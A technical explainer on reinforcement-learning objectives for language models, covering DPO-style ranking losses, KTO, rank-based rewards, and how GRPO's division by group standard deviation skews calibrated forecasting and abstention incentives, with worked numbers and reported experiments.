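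The implicit reward $\hat r$ has a definite level, but that level doesn't measure quality. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1 on every prompt, so the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses is always 1. A prompt with only good answers can therefore have exactly the same implicit rewards as a prompt with only bad ones.

When a prompt has more than two possible answers, the DPO loss on a single pair also leaves the total probability of those two answers undetermined. Suppose the reference model gives each answer in the pair a probability of 1 per cent. A policy that gives them 2 and 0.5 per cent has the same loss as one that gives them 0.02 and 0.005 per cent, because the ratio between the two probabilities is 4 in both cases. DPO can therefore lower the probability of both answers and raise the probability of responses that no judge has compared.

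Other ranking methods differ in when they stop widening the gap. SLiC, from 2023, uses a margin loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)\big).$$

With a margin of $\delta$, a pair stops contributing to the loss once the preferred answer's log-probability is $\delta$ higher than the other's. RRHF compares all pairs in a list by their average log-probability per token and uses a margin of zero, so a pair stops contributing as soon as its order is right. DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to $\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_-) - \hat r(x,y_+)\big)$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward and $y_+$ is the preferred answer. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher, but it never reaches zero.

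SLiC and RRHF also include a supervised term that raises the probability of a good answer. This partly constrains the answers' absolute probabilities, which the ranking leaves free. LiPO, from 2024, learns from a list of answers with graded labels. It gives more weight to pairs whose labels and ranks are further apart, so it keeps some information about the size of each difference. All three methods compare answers only within a prompt, so they can't learn which prompts have good answers.

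*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) keeps the reward model and samples fresh answers, but it learns from two answers at a time. Before clipping, its update is proportional to

$$\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

The constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels in each update, but with a batch mean as the baseline it cancels only on average. RLOO with a group of two gives the same update direction, because its advantages are $r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2 - r_1$.

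### Single labels of good and bad

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, introduced in *KTO* (2024), replaces comparisons with a single label for each response, desirable or undesirable. Let $u(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. KTO then maximises

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_+\,\sigma\big(\beta(u(x,y) - z)\big) & \text{for a desirable response,} \\ \lambda_-\,\sigma\big(\beta(z - u(x,y))\big) & \text{for an undesirable one,} \end{cases}$$

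where $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ set the weight of each label. The reference point $z$ is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) traces the idea to prospect theory, a theory of human decisions in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth.

Unlike a comparison, these labels can show that both answers to a prompt are good or that both are bad. If both are bad, a judge who must choose still picks a winner, and DPO raises it relative to the other. With KTO, the judge can label both undesirable, and training pushes both of their probabilities down. If both are labelled desirable, training pushes both up. The policy's probabilities still have to add up to 1, so it can make bad answers less likely only by making others more likely, and those may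 not have labels. The labels must also mean the same thing on every prompt. If judges are stricter about poems than about programs, the labels reintroduce the arbitrary offset.

In the paper that introduced it, KTO matched or beat preference-based methods. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, adds that KTO works well with unequal numbers of good and bad labels, because each label has its own term in the loss.

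### Replacing scores with ranks

Reward models also produce outliers, which a group mean does not handle well. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, replace the scores in a group with ranks. The best answer has rank 1 and the worst has rank $k_{\max}$. When no program can check the answers, an answer with rank $k$ gets the reward

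$$\frac{k_{\max} - k}{k_{\max} - 1},$$

which runs from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. GRPO then computes advantages from these rewards as usual. The table compares the result with advantages based on the scores themselves.

| Scores of four answers | Group-centred | Group-standardised | Ranks, then standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 6 | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
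| −1, −2, −3, −4 | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | +0.15, +0.05, −0.05, −0.15 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 30, 3, 2, 1 | +21, −6, −7, −8 | +1.73, −0.49, −0.58, −0.66 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

All three methods discard the level, so the best of four bad answers gets the same advantage as the best of four good ones. Centring keeps the size of the gaps between scores, while standardising keeps only their proportions. Ranks keep only the order, so the advantages don't show by how much the best answer won. In the last row, using ranks changes the second-best answer's advantage from negative to positive. Ranks limit the damage if the score of 30 is an error, but they lose useful information if that answer really is far better than the rest.

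Niu and colleagues argue that reward scores grow without limit because the Bradley–Terry loss for a pair of answers keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens. The average loss keeps falling only when all judges prefer the same answer. If 80 per cent of them prefer one answer, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39.

For tasks with a verifiable reward $s$ of 1 or 0, they use ranks as a small bonus:

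$$s + 0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{k_{\max}}{k} - 1\right).$$

Correct answers always rank above wrong ones. Among correct answers, clearly shorter ones rank higher, and a ranking model orders those of similar length. The rank-based bonus creates an update from groups that would otherwise produce none. In a group of eight correct answers with eight different ranks, dividing by the standard deviation turns the small bonuses into advantages from +1.12 to −1.58.

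Training would then penalise some correct answers heavily. To prevent this, Niu and colleagues don't let a correct answer's advantage fall below −0.001 or a wrong answer's rise above +0.001. This restores some of the absolute level that ranking removes. In the group of eight correct answers, four keep a positive advantage and the other four get almost zero, so training reinforces correct answers overall. When all eight answers are wrong, training penalises them overall.

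Niu and colleagues trained two models on mathematics and logic problems, using groups of eight responses. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4 per cent with the rank bonus, 53.4 with GRPO and 54.0 with DAPO. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9, 62.9 and 64.2 respectively. On two sets of logic puzzles, the smaller model scored 24.8 per cent with the rank bonus and 12.5 with GRPO, while the larger model scored 64.8 and 54.3.

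Much of the gain may not depend on ranking answers by quality. In a separate test on four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3 per cent and the full method 38.0. When Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise ranked them at random, the average was 37.5. If this control kept the limits on advantages, it would still have made answers more likely in all-correct groups and less likely in all-wrong ones. The gain disappeared with larger groups, which are less often all correct or all wrong. With 16 responses per prompt, both GRPO and the full method averaged 55.4 per cent on eight benchmarks.

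Niu and colleagues also replaced the group mean with a fixed baseline, 0.5 for GRPO and 1 for their own method. Accuracy dropped, and training became unstable. A fixed baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged when the samples come from the current policy, so noise in the gradient estimates is a likely cause.

Writing tasks provide a more direct test of ranks, because no program checks the answers. Niu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either an existing reward model's scores or ranks derived from them. Using ranks instead of scores raised the result on a writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Their own ranking model, which reads several answers together and orders them directly, raised it to 81.3. That model was trained on different data from the two reward models, so the larger gain can't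 be credited to ranks alone.

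## Why can standardised rewards make a model overconfident?

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can make a model overconfident when it states the probability of an uncertain event. A developer can choose a reward that is highest on average when the model states its honest probability. But the trainer scores every answer in a group against the same outcome, and the spread of the scores depends on which outcome occurred. Dividing by that spread changes how much each possible outcome counts, so the honest probability no longer gets the highest average reward.

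### Rewards for honest probabilities

Suppose a model reports a probability $q$ that an event will happen. Let $a$ be 1 if it then happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two common rewards are

$$r_{\text{Brier}} = -(q-a)^2, \qquad r_{\log} = a\log q + (1-a)\log(1-q).$$

Both are *strictly proper scoring rules*, which means a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting its true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea back to at least 1952.

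Take an event with a true chance of 70 per cent. The average Brier reward for reporting $q$ is

$$-0.7(1-q)^2 - 0.3q^2 = -0.21 - (q-0.7)^2,$$

which is highest at $q = 0.7$.

| Report | Brier reward if it happens | Brier reward if it doesn't | Average Brier reward | Average log reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.90 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
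| 0.99 | −0.0001 | −0.98 | −0.29 | −1.39 |

If a model is right seven times in ten, reporting 90 per cent confidence instead of 70 raises its reward by 0.08 when it is right and lowers it by 0.32 when it is wrong. The honest report of 70 per cent gives a higher average reward because the loss, though less frequent, is four times as large as the gain.

### What the division does to the best report

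Suppose a group contains two forecasts for this event, 70 and 90 per cent. If the event happens, the centred advantages are −0.04 for the honest forecast and +0.04 for the overconfident one. If it doesn't, they are +0.16 and −0.16. The overconfident forecast has an average advantage of $0.7 \times 0.04 - 0.3 \times 0.16 = -0.02$, so training makes it less likely.

GRPO divides by 0.04 in one case and by 0.16 in the other, so the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The overconfident forecast's average advantage becomes $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$. The higher of two forecasts scores better whenever the event happens, so training in groups of two favours the higher forecast for any event with a chance above 50 per cent, however high that forecast is.

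Within a group, the division still multiplies every advantage by the same number. But the same prompt, or prompts the model can't tell apart, can have different outcomes, each with its own divisor. GRPO therefore reweights outcomes as it does hard and easy prompts.

For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximate formula. Let $c$ be the true chance of the event. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and typical standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the same quantities when it doesn't. The average standardised advantage of reporting $q$ is then about

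$$\frac{c}{\sigma_1}\big(r(q,1)-\mu_1\big) + \frac{1-c}{\sigma_0}\big(r(q,0)-\mu_0\big).$$

This would be the true advantage without the divisors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$. The divisors make the scoring rule behave as if the odds of the event were $c/\sigma_1$ to $(1-c)/\sigma_0$, so the best report matches those odds instead of the true ones.

If the policy's reports cluster closely around some value $m$, each standard deviation is proportional to how steeply the reward changes at $m$. For the Brier reward, the slopes are $2(1-m)$ if the event happens and $2m$ if it doesn't. The best report $q^*$ therefore satisfies

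$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

The log reward gives the same result, because its slopes, $1/m$ and $1/(1-m)$, have the same ratio. For an event with a true chance of 70 per cent, the formula gives:

| Reports cluster around | Best report, centred only | Best report, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

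With standardisation, the best report is higher than the policy's current reports. It rises as they rise, and the two meet only at 100 per cent. For an event with a chance of exactly 50 per cent, however, the best report is whatever the policy already reports, so the reward doesn't move a wrong forecast back towards 50.

Bereket and Leskovec found the same feedback loop when they simulated GRPO's advantages for an event with a 70 per cent probability, using the log reward. When the policy spread its reports evenly between 1 and 99 per cent, the advantages were close to the true ones because the two standard deviations were about equal. GRPO overestimated the advantage of overconfident reports when the policy was centred on 70 per cent, and overestimated it more when the policy was close to 100 per cent. Training can therefore start in the right direction and then push the model towards overconfidence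 once its reports cluster around the true probability.

The Brier reward produced a similar pattern. Bereket and Leskovec suspected that other strictly proper rules would too, but did not prove it. The formula above supports their suspicion for smooth rules and tightly clustered reports, since the ratio of the two slopes is always $m/(1-m)$.

### Two experiments

Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on artificial data. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random chance of "yes", and used that chance to draw one answer to each question. Their model could report any whole percentage from 1 to 99, and was a table with one parameter for each pairing of a category and a report. Its only input was the question's category, so its best possible report was the percentage of answers in that category that were "yes".

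The second task used real biological data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. Bereket and Leskovec asked Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, how likely suppressing a given gene was to strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. In half of the examples, it did. They trained the model with four responses per prompt and tested it on genes it had not seen suppressed in training.

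Both tasks used the log reward. The main measure was *expected calibration error*, the average gap, across ten bins of forecasts, between the predicted probability and how often the event happened. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one. Accuracy counts any forecast above 50 per cent as a "yes".

| Method | Calibration error, artificial | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, artificial | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, artificial | Accuracy, genes |
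|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, the model trained with GRPO forecast 99 per cent for every category with a chance of "yes" above one half and 1 per cent for every other. Its forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent for 75.1 per cent of questions, but its confidence was 99 per cent, and the difference is the calibration error of 0.239. Exaggeration did not reduce accuracy, because it left each forecast on the same side of 50 per cent, but it did lower AUROC, because a category with a 55 per cent chance of "yes" got the same forecast as one with a 95 per cent chance.

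Clipping did not cause the overconfidence. On the artificial data, changing the number of updates per batch from one to ten, or the clipping threshold from 0.2 to 0.001, made almost no difference to the results. On the gene task, all four methods used clipping, and three were well calibrated.

The gene task may overstate how badly GRPO would do in practice. For each of the other methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best reward on validation data, which was step 180. They used the same step for GRPO, although its validation reward had begun to fall early in the run, because they wanted to see the effect of continued training. A developer who watched the validation reward would have stopped sooner and probably ended up with a less overconfident model.

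### Forecasts of real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had found the problem a few months earlier, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier reward and four forecasts per question. With standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of its forecasts on later questions were below 10 or above 90 per cent, many of them exactly 0 or 100. Without the division by the standard deviation, the share was 7.9 per cent. They explained that standardising shrinks the large penalty for a rare confident mistake, as in the example of two forecasts above.

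Removing the division caused some answers in their runs to switch between English and Chinese or break down into gibberish. In a larger run, they penalised such text, which made gibberish and extreme forecasts less common than in the worst of the earlier runs.

The distortion doesn't always produce overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. If outcome $k$ has a true chance $c_k$, and the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma_k$ across the policy's reports when that outcome occurs, then in large groups GRPO favours the report

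$$\tilde q_k = \frac{c_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j c_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant in GRPO's denominator. This equals the true distribution only if all the standard deviations are equal. If the more likely outcomes also have the smaller standard deviations, the favoured report is more confident than the truth. Otherwise it can be less confident, or move probability from one outcome to another.

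In the first row of the earlier table, the report becomes less confident. The true chance is 70 per cent, but while the policy's reports cluster around 30 per cent, GRPO favours a report of 50 per cent.

Standardised rewards can also shift probability from one outcome to another. Suppose three candidates have true chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent of winning an election. The policy gives each about a third, and its reports differ only in how much they give the first candidate, with the rest split evenly. Under the log reward, the standard deviation is then twice as large when the first candidate wins as when another candidate does. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it favours a report of about 33, 40 and 27 per cent, which wrongly makes the second candidate the favourite. This target changes as soon as the policy moves, so it doesn't predict where training will end.

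Ye and colleagues compared training with and without the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched dated news articles before each forecast. They used 16 forecasts per group and tested the model on 230 later events, most with more than two possible outcomes. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.731.

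| Reward used in training | Brier score, with division | Brier score, without | Unreadable forecasts, with division | Unreadable forecasts, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

Training with the division made the forecasts worse than the untrained model's. Roughly half of the gap in the first row comes from unreadable forecasts, which automatically got the worst score. In the second row, unreadable forecasts were about equally rare, so nearly all of the gap reflects worse probabilities. The accuracy of the model's top choice did not differ significantly in either comparison. Both models trained with the division were overconfident, although the theory allows other outcomes.

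The proposition covers only part of this training. It assumes that all forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence, but the model ran separate searches for each attempt. It also assumes a very large group.

When rewards are only centred, the choice of scoring rule affects the result. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five strictly proper rules and no division. Calibration error on 965 new questions fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log reward, 0.057 with the Brier reward and 0.095 with a rule that mostly distinguishes between forecasts near 50 per cent. Standardising in groups of two would have erased these differences, because it preserves only which forecast scored higher, and all strictly proper rules agree on that once the outcome is known.

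### When the effect appears

This overconfidence does much harm only when the model can't tell the outcome from the prompt. If it can work out the answer, the honest report is already close to 0 or 100 per cent, and pushing it further does little harm. An outcome can be uncertain to the model even if it isn't random. In both of Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, each question had one fixed answer, but the model could not distinguish questions whose answer was "yes" from similar ones whose answer was "no".

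The distortion also requires the responses in a group to share an outcome, as forecasts of the same event do. When a model reports confidence in its own answer, a group may contain both right and wrong answers, and their rewards are all divided by the same number. In a large group that number is almost the same each time, so it doesn't reweight right and wrong answers. But if the model nearly always gives the same answer, the answers in a group are right or wrong together, and the distortion returns.

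Finally, the divisor has to depend on that one outcome. Weather forecasters have a similar problem with *skill scores*, which compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery explain that these scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. Suppose the reference always gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. On a single day, the skill score divides the forecaster's Brier penalty by 0.49 if it rains and by 0.09 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50 per cent would get the best expected skill score by reporting 16 per cent.

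Over many days, the divisor becomes an average that no single day can change much, so misreporting gains almost nothing. Similarly, dividing by the standard deviation of a large batch should be safer than dividing by the group's, because one question's outcome hardly affects the batch's spread. None of these experiments tested whether it is.

Even without the division, a model can become overconfident if its reward ignores confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, left out the division when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require combining several facts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's calibration error on other kinds of question rose from 0.40 to 0.46. When they also had the model state its confidence during training and added a Brier reward for it, the error fell to 0.21 and accuracy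 did not drop. A model trained this way can give its best guess and say how confident it is in that guess, whereas another model might decline to answer.

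## When do relative rewards teach a model to say "I don't know"?

Relative rewards teach a model to say "I don't know" only if that response scores higher than a wrong answer. The size of the penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure the model should be before it answers. Dividing the relative rewards by the group's standard deviation can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Some runs end with a model that says "I don't know" to nearly every question, including those it can answer.

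### Rewards of 1 and 0

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. In a group of eight responses with one correct answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers, the mean reward is 0.125. Subtracting that mean gives the correct answer an advantage of +0.875 and each of the other seven responses −0.125. An abstention never gets a positive advantage, because no response scores below 0. A guess is sometimes right, so guessing earns more on average than abstaining, even when the chance of being right is small.

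If the model never gets a question right, no group of responses to it produces a training signal, so training on that question neither encourages nor discourages guessing. But a model that learns to answer whenever it has a small chance of being right may well also answer when it has no chance.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the loss of abstention in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 40,000 competition problems in mathematics, and every prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Another model had made the test problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. After training, the models abstained on 0 to 2 per cent of these problems and on 1 to 16 per cent of unanswerable factual questions. The training used PPO, which does not compare answers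 within groups, so such comparison did not cause the loss.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only abstaining earned the reward of 1. Three of the models abstained on 73 to 90 per cent of the unanswerable test problems, while the smallest stayed at 1 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by a few points, and by as much as 10 on AMC23. This method requires problems that the developer knows are unanswerable. It doesn't reward a model for abstaining when it doesn't know the answer to an answerable question.

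Models that search for evidence also learn to say "I don't know" less often. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and rewarded it only for exact matches. They tested it on questions for which they had removed the passage containing the answer. Before training, the model abstained on 47 per cent of these questions. Within 100 training steps, it abstained on only 3 to 14 per cent, depending on the run.

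### A separate score for abstentions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They trained with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used a language model to judge the answers. In a group of two responses, an abstention gets an advantage of +1 if the other response is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where its other attempts fail and to answer where they succeed.

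For comparison, Wei and colleagues also trained with just two scores, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The table gives averages over four question sets for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that received retrieved documents with each question.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| +1 / −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| +1 / 0 / −1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

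The model trained with the third score gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers than the untrained model, and more correct ones. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained on 84.5 per cent and got the rest wrong, while the two-score model got nearly all of them wrong.

How sure should a model be before it answers? Let $p$ now stand for the chance that an answer is right if the model gives one, and let a wrong answer cost $L$. Answering earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer when

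$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. Wei and colleagues' penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 per cent. A penalty of 0.1 lowers it to 9 per cent, and a penalty of 4.5 raises it to 82 per cent. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 99 per cent certain needs a penalty of 99.

Changing the score for an abstention also moves the threshold. If a wrong answer still scores −1 and an abstention scores $r$, the threshold is $(1+r)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried abstention scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. As intended, the trained models abstained more often at higher thresholds, on 15, 24 and 34 per cent of CRAG questions respectively.

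### How standardisation erases the penalty

Group-centred advantages keep the threshold because they follow the gradient of the average reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove it. Suppose a group of eight contains two abstentions and six wrong answers. The mean reward is $-0.75L$ and the standard deviation is $0.433L$. Centring gives the abstentions an advantage of $+0.75L$ and the wrong answers $-0.25L$. Dividing these by the standard deviation then cancels $L$.

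| Group of eight | Response | Centred, $L = 0.1$ | Centred, $L = 4.5$ | Standardised, any $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | Abstention | +0.075 | +3.38 | +1.73 |
| 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | Wrong answer | −0.025 | −1.13 | −0.58 |
| 7 abstentions, 1 wrong | Wrong answer | −0.088 | −3.94 | −2.65 |
| 7 abstentions, 1 correct | Correct answer | +0.875 | +0.875 | +2.65 |

The penalty's size can affect the standardised advantages only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because when a group has only two different scores, standardising removes the size of the gap between them.

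When one response in a group answers and the other seven abstain, the answer gets a relative reward of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. If the model abstains most of the time, nearly all the groups that produce an update look like this, so training favours answering only when more than half the answers are right. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that the threshold for answering moves to 50 per cent, whatever the penalty, once groups contain fewer than one answer on average.

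With a penalty of 4.5, this makes the model answer too often, because training encourages answers that the developer meant to prevent, those with a 50 to 82 per cent chance of being right. With a penalty of 0.1, it makes the model say "I don't know" too often, because training discourages answers with a 9 to 50 per cent chance of being right.

A small penalty for wrong answers can discourage answering when it should encourage it, well before answers become rare. Suppose the model answers a question half the time and one answer in five is right. With a penalty of 0.1, the average reward for answering is $0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = +0.12$, compared with 0 for "I don't know", so answering should become more common. But 43 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. In nearly all of these, dividing by the standard deviation turns the 0.1 difference between a wrong answer and "I don't know"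 into advantages as large as those from a difference of 1. Averaged over all groups, the standardised update makes answering less likely, while the centred update makes it more likely.

Yang and colleagues saw this in their search agent. With a penalty of 0.1 and standard GRPO, it abstained on 61 to 79 per cent of answerable questions within 50 steps. With centred advantages, the penalty worked as a dial. Raising it from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 increased abstention on questions without evidence from 31 to 41, 42 and 45 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 24.7 to 20.9 per cent at the higher penalties. (Abstention survived at a penalty of 0 because the training set included questions with the evidence removed, where abstaining earned +1.)

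### Collapse without standardisation

Removing the division doesn't rule out total abstention. Che and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy that first chooses whether to answer and then what to answer. The model answers with probability $a = \sigma(v)$ and receives an average reward of $m = p - L(1-p)$ when it does. The expected reward is therefore $am$, and its gradient with respect to $v$ is $a(1-a)m$, which is positive when $p$ is above the threshold and negative when it is below. If every question had its own $v$, each $v$ would move in the right direction.

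A language model uses the same parameters for different questions. Suppose the model would get half of its questions right 90 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent of the time, and the penalty is 4.5. Answering earns an average of +0.45 on the easier questions and −3.4 on the harder ones, so the best policy answers only the easier half. But if a single $v$ controlled all the questions, the average reward of −1.475 across both halves would push it down, and the model would stop answering even the easier ones.

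A real model could still learn to distinguish the two kinds of question, but it learns this from the answers it gives, and those soon become rare. Learning almost stops because the factor $a(1-a)$ falls from 0.11 when the model answers 88 per cent of questions to 0.0001 when it answers one in 10,000. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.3 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

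A KL penalty would seem to prevent this, since it pulls the policy back towards a reference model that answers most questions. But its pull on $v$ contains the same factor. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ and a starting value of $v_0$, the full gradient is

$$a(1-a)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big].$$

As answers become rare, the push down on $v$ and the pull back towards $v_0$ both weaken. In the example with a single $v$, the two balance only when $\beta(v_0 - v) = 1.475$. Even with $\beta = 0.05$, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical, $v$ must fall by 29.5 before they balance. A model that started by answering 88 per cent of questions would then answer about one in a trillion.

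The KL penalty for abstaining on everything is also finite. For this model it is 2.1, or about 0.1 after multiplying by $\beta$, while abstaining on everything avoids an average loss of 1.3. A KL divergence measured in the opposite direction, with the reference model's probabilities as weights, would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero. It would keep the rate of answering roughly proportional to $\beta$, but people who train language models don't normally use it.

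In the policies that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse requires all of the following:

- Answering every question must lose points on average.
- The questions must share a bounded signal that controls whether the model answers.
- Abstention must be a separate action that the model can choose during training.

The first condition is common. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one. Its 2025 results covered more than 36 public models, and at least 33 of them scored below zero.

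Standardisation speeds up the collapse while groups still contain several answers, with the remaining loss shrinking as $1/t^2$ after $t$ steps instead of $1/t$. Once answers are rare, it replaces the designed penalty with an effective penalty of 1. Discarding silent groups doesn't help, because it leaves the average push per sampled response unchanged.

### Silencing a model that knows the answers

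Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short trivia questions. They updated all the parameters with RLOO, which does not use standardisation. They restricted the model's first token to two options, one for answering and one for abstaining, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They mixed questions that the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points.

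They then tracked 500 new questions of the easier type. In all three runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

A control run was identical except that the reward advantages on the harder questions were set to zero. Its median probability stayed at 1.000, which identifies those questions as the cause of the collapse. At the end of the collapsed run, the gradients of the reward and of the KL penalty on the decision to answer were both essentially zero, as the theory predicts.

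The 7-billion-parameter model was more cautious from the start, answering only 51 per cent of the questions it could answer when given the option to abstain. Its probability of answering still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it recovered to a median of 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions. This was a single run, and few developers would keep training for thousands of steps to see a recovery.

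These experiments show that RLOO can collapse, but Che and colleagues built the mixture of questions to meet the conditions for collapse. Both models also had to choose between two fixed tokens, and models that abstain in their own words might behave differently.

### Why some runs collapse and others don't

The same three scores that worked for Wei and colleagues led to heavy abstention when Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used them in *KARL*. They trained two models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from Google searches, without giving them documents. With batches of 64, the Llama model soon abstained on every question. All the answers in each group then got the same score, so the relative rewards were zero and the model couldn't recover. In the main runs, neither model abstained on every question, but by the end Llama abstained on 54 per cent and Qwen on 83 per cent.

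Gao and colleagues attribute what they call an "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups always push the model towards abstaining, and early in training they were the most common groups that influenced abstention.

The models' starting accuracy probably explains much of the contrast with *TruthRL*. When the penalty is 1, answering loses points on average if fewer than half the answers are right. *TruthRL*'s Llama model, given documents, started with 48.8 per cent correct answers and 43.5 per cent wrong ones on CRAG. In *KARL*, the Llama model started with 38.7 per cent correct and 55.3 per cent wrong. The Qwen model started with the fewest correct answers, 23.0 per cent, against 44.5 per cent wrong, and ended with the most abstentions. Che and colleagues also explain *TruthRL*'s success by starting accuracy, and add that standardisation can't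 distort a penalty that is already 1.

This doesn't fully explain the results that Wei and colleagues also report without documents, where answering lost points at first for both their models. Their Qwen model eventually abstained on about two thirds of CRAG questions but still answered a quarter of all the questions correctly. Losing points on average may therefore push a real model towards abstention without always making it abstain on every question. A small batch adds noise, which could matter because a model that reaches total abstention can't start answering again.

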